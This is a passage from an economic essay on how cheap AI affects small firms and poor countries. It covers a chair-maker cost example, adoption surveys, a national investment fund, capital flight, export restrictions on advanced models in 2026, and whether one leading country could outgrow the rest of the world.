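| $80 | $3.50 | −$10 | 1 year |

How far the price falls depends largely on whether the firms with AI compete with each other. A single firm with AI, whose rivals all have costs of $90, has little reason to charge much less than $90. Several firms with AI would undercut each other and push the price down towards $76.50.

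The owner could instead keep charging $100 and let some customers leave. Suppose $400,000 of her yearly costs are fixed and each chair costs another $50 to make. She then breaks even at 8,000 chairs a year. If a tenth of her remaining customers leave each year, she starts losing money in the third year and runs out in the fifth. She lasts longer this way than by charging $85, but her share of the market shrinks from the start.

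She can survive without matching her rivals' costs. At a price of $85, she would break even if she cut her costs by 5.6%, little more than a third of what her rivals saved. At $80, she would need to cut them by 11%.

So far, AI has rarely saved firms anything like 15%. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and the executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which used data on more than 12,000 European and American firms, estimates that AI raised output per worker by 4%, with medium and large firms gaining most. If wages are half of a firm's costs, that would cut costs by about 2%. Even if the owner's rivals passed all of that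 saving on to customers, the price of a chair would fall by less than $2, and she would keep most of her profit. But the models in both studies were weaker than the ones firms can buy now.

### How many small firms use AI

The OECD (2026) reports that 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones in its mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025. Two years earlier, the shares were 30.4% and 7%, according to ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*. Small firms' use grew faster in proportion, but the gap widened from about 23 to 35 percentage points.

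Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In Germany the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) ("More than one in three companies uses artificial intelligence in 2026"). Small firms remain far behind large ones in some countries. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms but only 15.3% of small ones use AI, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) ("Use of artificial intelligence is growing in companies").

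Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among U.S. firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI use has since started to grow among the smallest firms too. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) averaged the bureau's six latest surveys, up to early October, and found that AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine, and 23.3% among those with one to four.

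Other surveys give much higher numbers, partly because they reach different firms. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* describes one that recruited small and medium-sized firms online, and so reached firms that use digital tools more than most.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of American census data, found that 57% of firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. If a chair maker's large rival uses AI, the only effect may be that the rival's advertisements improve.

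### Good advice and bad choices

Giving a small firm AI doesn't always help it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Half got unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, tailored to local conditions. The other half got a business training guide, which almost none of them mentioned when later describing changes to their businesses.

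On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. However, owners who performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those above the median may have gained over 15%. These estimates come from the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, with the average owner getting nearly two dozen suggestions, but they followed different ones. The weaker owners were especially likely to lower their prices and spend money on advertising. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

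Lowering prices is risky for a firm with a thin margin. If the chair maker cut her price by 5%, she would have to sell 11% more chairs to earn the same profit. An adviser who knew her accounts could warn her of this, but the Kenyan owners' AI had only the information they typed in.

The trial took place in 2023, and a current model might ask better questions before giving advice. The median participant was 26 and had a college degree, so the owners weren't typical of the poorest traders. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, a trial in Tanzania that runs until the end of December 2026, may show how people with less schooling fare.

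A newer trial, reported in Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), was more encouraging. All 515 fast-growing start-ups in the trial received access to leading AI models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). Half also studied examples of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The start-ups that studied the examples found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

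That is a large effect for a few case studies, and it suggests that firms can learn a lot from what others have published. But the biggest gains went to the top tenth of firms. Some start-ups also had no revenue at the start, so the average is a poor guide to what an established chair maker could expect. And every firm in the trial had capable AI to help it apply the lessons.

### What the chair maker can copy

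Without such AI, the chair maker can still copy some of what her rivals do. She can see their prices, buy one of their chairs and take it apart, and read about their methods in trade magazines. These are the easy cases by the earlier tests for whether a strategy can be copied. She can also buy the same bookkeeping software as everyone else, perhaps more cheaply through a purchasing cooperative. This won't put her ahead, but she only needs to cut her costs by 5.6% to survive at a price of $85.

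She can't buy her rival's records of a million past orders, which may show months in advance what colours will sell. She may not even have her own records in a usable form. In the European Union in 2025, 89% of large firms but only 41% of small ones had software that connects purchasing, stock and accounts, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. For software that analyses a firm's data, the figures were 69% and 11%. If her stock list is in a paper notebook, she can't use even the best rented model to work out what to reorder until somebody types the list in.

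Speed is another problem. If her rival can design a chair in a week and she needs three months to copy it, the rival can sell each new design for most of a season before her copy is ready, and by then customers may want the next design.

### When cheap AI helps the small

Large firms have long had an advantage because they can afford lawyers, translators and night staff. A small firm that could never pay for them may gain more from cheap AI that does part of their work. In an OECD survey, *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, 31% of small and medium-sized firms used generative AI, and firms said it helped them make up for missing skills and workers.

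Small firms can also benefit from AI that belongs to somebody else. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven experiments on an international online marketplace where most sellers are small businesses. The marketplace added AI to different parts of its service for randomly chosen customers or products. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, probably because customers previously had nobody to ask. Improving search and product descriptions with AI raised sales by 2% to 3%, while AI in advertising had no detectable effect on sales.

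The sellers got these extra sales without AI of their own. Smaller sellers seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The sellers may not keep the money, though, because the marketplace controls the AI and can raise its fees. Much of the gain may also disappear if every marketplace adds a chatbot.

AI has also made it easier to start a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT came out, more small firms and fewer large ones opened in areas with more AI. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. But many of these products were never updated, and teams' share of the top-ranked products increased.

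All these new businesses are additional competitors for an existing small firm without AI. Self-published fiction is one example. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels sold on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Books with no detectable AI text accounted for nearly all the sales in early 2023 but only about 60% by the second quarter of 2026.

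Books without AI text lost ground because so many other books appeared, not because readers came to prefer AI-written ones. Over the whole period, books without AI text were 63% of titles but 73% of the best-selling 5%. Between 2023 and 2025, their average revenue per book, counting advance orders and the first 90 days on sale, fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth (fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror), where AI text arrived last and was least common. These are correlations, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes, but the results fit the explanation that the new books drew buyers away.

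A novelist who writes without AI can't match new rivals who use it by copying one of their successful books, because their strategy is to publish dozens of books a year. Even if she does better than most of them, she can still earn less than before.

### Selling before the value falls

A firm's owner can keep her share of the world's wealth even if the firm disappears. Suppose buyers pay four times yearly profit for firms like the chair maker's, and she sells hers for $400,000 before her rivals get AI. If she puts the money in an index fund, it will grow with the stock market, minus taxes, fees and whatever she spends.

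Timing the sale is difficult because the firm earns far more than the fund would while business is good. At a 7% return, profits of $100,000 a year for five years are worth about $410,000 today, so the owner gains by selling only if she expects the profits to end within about five years and the firm to be worth nothing afterward.

Buyers can make the same forecast as the owner. Someone who expects the price of chairs to drop to $85 in a year would pay at most $100,000 for roughly one more year of profit, plus the value of the equipment. They may also ask why she wants to sell, since she knows more about the business than they do.

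An AI-equipped rival could afford to pay more, because at $85 a chair it would earn $85,000 a year from her customers. If two rivals want those customers, she can let them bid against each other, but a single rival can wait until she closes and then get many of the customers without paying her.

For many owners, most of the profit is pay for their own work. The chair maker's costs have so far included a fair wage for her. If she instead pays herself $70,000 less than a hired manager would cost, a buyer who had to hire one would earn only $30,000 a year, and at the same multiple would offer $120,000. If the price of a chair then fell by $3, a buyer would pay only for the equipment and stock, although the business would still give her a living. A hairdresser who works alone may have little to sell except equipment and a list of customers.

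Selling early also can't protect all small-business owners at once. If the buyer has no capable AI either, the loss moves from one unassisted person to another. People without capable AI keep their share as a group only if buyers with capable AI pay more than the firms turn out to be worth, and those buyers are probably the least likely to overpay.

The chair maker can move some of her wealth out of the firm without finding a buyer for it. If she puts $50,000 of her profit into an index fund at the end of each year, she will have about $288,000 after five years at a 7% annual return, even if the firm is worthless by then. She has to start while the firm still makes a profit, and the money she invests can't also pay for new machines or software that might have kept the firm competitive.

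## Can a poor state keep its share?

A poor country is in a similar position to the chair maker. Its main asset is its people's labour, which may lose much of its value, and the country can't sell it in advance.

So far this asset has served poor countries well. Trammell and Patel write that over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries have to develop new technology to grow, while poor countries can import existing machines and methods that make their workers far more productive.

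According to Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), much of East Asia caught up by first exporting simple manufactured goods that took a lot of cheap labour. The exports brought in jobs, taxes and foreign currency, and people learned skills that they later used to make more complex goods. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on rice, but it chose to industrialise.

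### When machines replace cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show how AI could weaken this strategy. The world makes its goods from capital *K* and labour *L*, and total output is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ.

Capital earns a fraction *α* of world income and labour earns the rest. Suppose a poor country has a tenth of the world's labour and no capital. If *α* is 0.3, the country gets a tenth of 70%, or 7% of world income. If AI lets capital do more of the work and *α* rises to 0.4, the country's share falls to 6%.

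| Capital per unit of labour | Change in world output | Change in the poor country's income | Its share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7% | −8% | Falls from 7% to 6% |
| 10 | +26% | +8% | Falls from 7% to 6% |

The country ends up poorer than before if capital is scarce, and richer but with a smaller share if capital is plentiful. Korinek and Stiglitz add that owners may respond to AI by accumulating more capital, which can raise wages again in the long run unless the owners of land or other scarce resources take the gains. Even with higher wages, labour would get a smaller share of income in this model.

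Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case of full automation, in which countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. A country that started with a thirtieth of the world's average capital per person would have about a thirtieth of the world's average income per person, however hard its people worked.

Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources' share of world income is only about 5%. Foreigners also own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. A country with 1% of the world's natural resources, half of them foreign-owned, would get about 0.025% of world income from them. AI could also reduce demand for some resources, which would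 hurt the countries that export them.

Trammell and Patel expect the 5% to rise eventually if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though this may take a long time. A poor state that leases its land instead of selling it would still own the land if that happened.

### What a ten-year lag costs

Even if poor countries adopt the same machines as rich ones, they may do so later. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay by a grantmaker who works on economic growth in poor countries, models this delay by assuming that poor countries automate along the same path as rich ones, but ten years behind.

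The same delay leaves a country further behind when growth is faster. If two countries follow the same income path ten years apart, the later one has 82% of the leader's income when growth is 2% a year, and 19% when growth is 18%. In the essay's central scenario, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and reach growth of 18% a year. Average income in developing countries is then about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

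Most mainstream economists expect AI to add far less growth, between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year according to the essay. A country that missed out on an extra 1.5 points a year for ten years would have about 14% less income than if it had grown at the faster rate.

The essay bases its guess of ten years mainly on research by Comin and Mestieri, who measured how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has been widening. The essay's model also suggests how the lag depends on how quickly machines become cheaper. If poor countries face a cost disadvantage of *c* (the cost of a machine relative to local labour, compared with the same ratio in rich countries), the lag is

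time for machine costs to halve × log₂ *c*.

With a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, this gives about ten years. The essay also gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. A robot's cost has to halve about five times to fall from $65,000 to $2,000, which takes 15 years at the same rate.

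During those 15 years, low pay protects jobs in Lilongwe. But if a robot that does the same work costs $10,000 a year, no employer will pay a person more than that. South Korean workers could move from making cheap goods to well-paid jobs over several decades. For workers who start the same move now, the most they can earn may fall as their pay rises toward it.

A fixed lag may also be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, points out that many poor countries have never fully adopted earlier technologies such as electricity. Income per person in Britain was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now.

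### A national fund

A government, like an individual, can try to keep its country's share by index holding, using a national fund to buy a slice of the world's assets. In a conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel asked what countries such as India and Nigeria should do if they produce neither AI models nor the hardware for them. Trammell thought they should start investing in the global economy now. He had no strong preference between a national fund and subsidies that help citizens invest for themselves.

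Imas said the result depends on who profits from AI. Most of the gains from electricity went to the people and businesses that used it, not to electricity companies. Social media companies kept much more of the gains from social media. If AI turns out like electricity, Nigeria can buy an ordinary index fund and use open models. If a few companies keep the profits, a fund that doesn't own them will fall behind. Patel guessed that Nigeria owns little of Anthropic or SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips.

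An imaginary country can illustrate how much a fund could secure. Its 20 million people earn $600 a year each, or $12 billion in total. Its buildings, farms and other capital are worth $40 billion and it owes foreigners $9 billion, which leaves $31 billion in net wealth. If the world has 8 billion people and $500 trillion in assets, this country has 0.25% of the people and about 0.006% of the wealth. Keeping that share would leave its wealth per person at about one-fortieth of the world average.

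The country saves $1.2 billion a year but needs most of it at home, so it puts $240 million a year into the fund. World assets return 7% a year, and their owners reinvest everything. The first payment buys 0.000048% of the world's assets. The same payment ten years later buys about half that share, because the assets have nearly doubled in value. After 20 years, the fund owns the share that $2.7 billion would buy today. Even if the government pays in forever, the fund's share will never exceed what $3.7 billion would buy today, or about $180 per person. If world assets returned 30% a year, the limit would be $1 billion.

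So higher returns make late saving almost useless for gaining share, which supports Trammell's advice to start now. If national income grew as fast as world assets, the payments could grow too, and each would buy the same share. But a country that depends on cheap labour can't count on its income growing that fast.

The fund could still greatly raise living standards. After 20 years at 7%, it would hold about $10.5 billion. If automation then raised returns to 30%, it would earn around $160 a year for each person, more than a quarter of what they earn now. Falling prices could let that money buy more. Trammell makes a similar point about small savings, although he worries that poor countries have so little invested in the world economy that they could face a long bad period first. But if the government spent all the returns, the fund would stop growing and its share would quickly shrink.

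If the country pays 9% on its loans, it gains more by repaying them than by buying assets that return 7%. If it borrows from a development bank at a fixed 2%, the assets earn more than the loan costs, but the country still has to repay the loan if markets crash.

Money put into the fund also can't be invested at home. A power line that returns 12% is a better use of money than an index fund that returns 7%, and local firms can't use much automation without reliable electricity. But the line's value may fall along with wages if it depends on factories that employ cheap labour. A fund invested abroad protects the country against that loss.

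### When capital can leave

A poor state could instead try to tax robot factories on its own soil. Full automation could help it attract them, because factories would no longer need skilled workers nearby. But Trammell and Patel explain that owners could just as easily move to a country with lower taxes.

Investors can respond to a tax rise without moving any machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor leaves the old factories where they are and builds every new one in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital in around a decade if the return is 5%, or in less than a year if it is 100%. A poor state could therefore host many factories and collect almost nothing from them. It could tax land and minerals more safely, since they can't be moved.

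People in poor countries may send their own savings abroad too. According to the essay on catch-up growth, capital would probably flow to rich countries if returns rose there first. That would raise interest rates in poor countries and make machines even less affordable.

A national fund benefits from being able to invest anywhere, but other governments can freeze what it owns. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held there. Disputes with private creditors can also lead to freezes. In 2017 a bank froze about $22 billion of Kazakhstan's national fund during a dispute over an arbitration award of roughly $500 million.

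A fund can spread its assets across several countries and banks. But an index fund has to invest heavily where the world's valuable companies are, so it can't avoid depending on a few governments, which may also control the best AI.

### Which states got the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. According to Computer Weekly, British banks got access at the end of that month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries. The 14 include India, but most are rich allies of the United States, and none is a low-income country.

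Even allies soon found that their access was insecure. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access.

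Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as a notice quoted by Willison (2026) shows.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from governments and politicians. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

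The European Union already had a plan to reduce its dependence. The plan aims for about $490 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years, which is about 40 years of the imaginary country's national income. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so even rich countries have little to pool.

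### What money abroad can't supply

The imaginary country's fund could pay for AI, but a foreign government could not legally have bought access to Fable 5 at any price during those 18 days in June. States face the same problem in defence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Nolan's readers that the most capable models now help determine who wins wars, through drones, defences against drones, and cybersecurity. A state without such models has to buy protection from a state that has them, and that state can refuse to sell.

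Poor states may need cybersecurity most. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that emerging and developing countries may be disproportionately exposed to attackers who look for weak defences, according to eNCA's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*. *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Kenya's banks already lose billions of shillings a year to cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

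States without access still benefit when others repair software that everyone uses. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and many of the newer partners maintain programs that governments around the world rely on. A ministry in a poor country gets these repairs if somebody there installs them. But nobody abroad is likely to check a program written only for that country's tax office. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that countries also need early warning of new capabilities, so they can prepare before the risks spread.

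Tax collection depends less on having the best AI. Korinek and Stiglitz note that poor countries struggle to raise taxes because so much work is informal. If taxi drivers find passengers through an app, the app records what they earn, and the government can tax those earnings with ordinary software. Taxing the foreign company that runs the app is harder. Korinek and Stiglitz propose international rules that would let countries tax transactions within their borders, but poor countries can't adopt such rules alone. Automation also reduces revenue from wage taxes just as more people need help.

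The fund gives the state little bargaining power either. A shareholder with 0.0007% of every company can't influence any of them. The state may get better terms by controlling a mineral or a site for data centres that companies can't easily replace.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A poor state could lose its share even if nobody attacks it or takes its property. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) is about whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output.

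Countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative size, but Davidson expects AI to make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because output can pay for more machine workers, who produce more output. If an economy starts with output *Y*₀ and grows at a rate *g*₀ that rises in proportion to output, its output after *t* years is

*Y*₀/(1 − *g*₀*t*).

Suppose one country is twice as large as another, so it starts out growing at 4% a year and the smaller one at 2%. After 20 years, the larger country is five times its original size and six times as large as the smaller one. After 24 years, it is 26 times as large as the smaller one. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 25, so it can describe only a limited period, but that could be long enough to make the smaller country irrelevant.

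One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and grow together. A single country can then outgrow the others only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

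Davidson is fairly convinced by another objection, that other countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI would also be most profitable when combined with factories and workers abroad. For example, an American company might sell advice to German manufacturers, who would then build robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, and that it would target authoritarian countries.

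The events of June 2026 support both sides. A government quickly cut foreigners off from a leading model, but the ban lasted 18 days and gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. To outgrow the world, a government would have to keep up such restrictions for years while its own companies lost foreign customers. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of American ones, partly through distillation.

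Copying could become harder once AIs do all the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that no human employees will know the secrets by then, so spies will have nobody to recruit. With a long enough head start, even a small nation could then outgrow the rest, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

A poor state has less protection than Germany in either case. It has few factories for American AI to improve, so less technology would reach it through trade. It might also be left out of a bloc formed to exclude somebody else. Its national fund could keep up if it owned shares in the leader's companies and the leader kept honouring foreign shareholders' claims. This seems plausible if the leader pulled ahead just because its companies were successful. A government deliberately trying to outgrow the world would have less reason to let foreigners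 share the gains.

### Skipping stages

Poor countries have sometimes moved straight to a newer technology. Imas gives the example of mobile banking, which is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany. He also suggests that if open models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, everyone will soon get whatever capabilities the leaders have. Once a ministry has downloaded an open model, no government can switch it off.

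Falling prices could shorten the delay further. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI for a given standard of work falls 13-fold a year, which means it halves about every three months. At that rate, under the essay's formula, a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage would lag by less than a year, compared with ten years for machines whose costs halve every three years. The lag therefore depends heavily on whether future growth comes mainly from software or from expensive equipment.

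Software may be enough for some work. The essay's example is a Nigerian chemical plant that lacks engineers and might get their knowledge from an AI instead. But more of a poor country's output comes from farming and mining, where a chatbot can't do the physical work. Smartphones are useful on farms and relatively cheap, yet they took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa.

Use of language models also lags in poor countries, according to an IMF study of Windows computers that the essay cites. In the IMF's high-adoption scenario, AI raises Sub-Saharan Africa's output by a total of about 4% over ten years. The region could still lose share if rich countries gained more.

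Trammell would prioritize investing in the world economy over training workers, because AI could arrive quickly, but he would do both in case it arrives slowly. Patel doubts that training is a promising strategy for countries whose schools are already poor. But some forecasts of failure have been badly wrong. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that in the 1960s the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted that Asia would never develop.

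Poor states could also buy AI together. If 20 countries the size of the imaginary one each paid $10 million a year, less than 0.1% of their income, they would have $200 million a year to spend on computing power, technical staff and translation into local languages. They could run open models in data centres in several member countries, so no single government could shut down the whole system. The group would still need to import chips, and an export ban could cut off new ones. But it could keep using the chips and models it already had, which a small country might not have been able to afford on its own.
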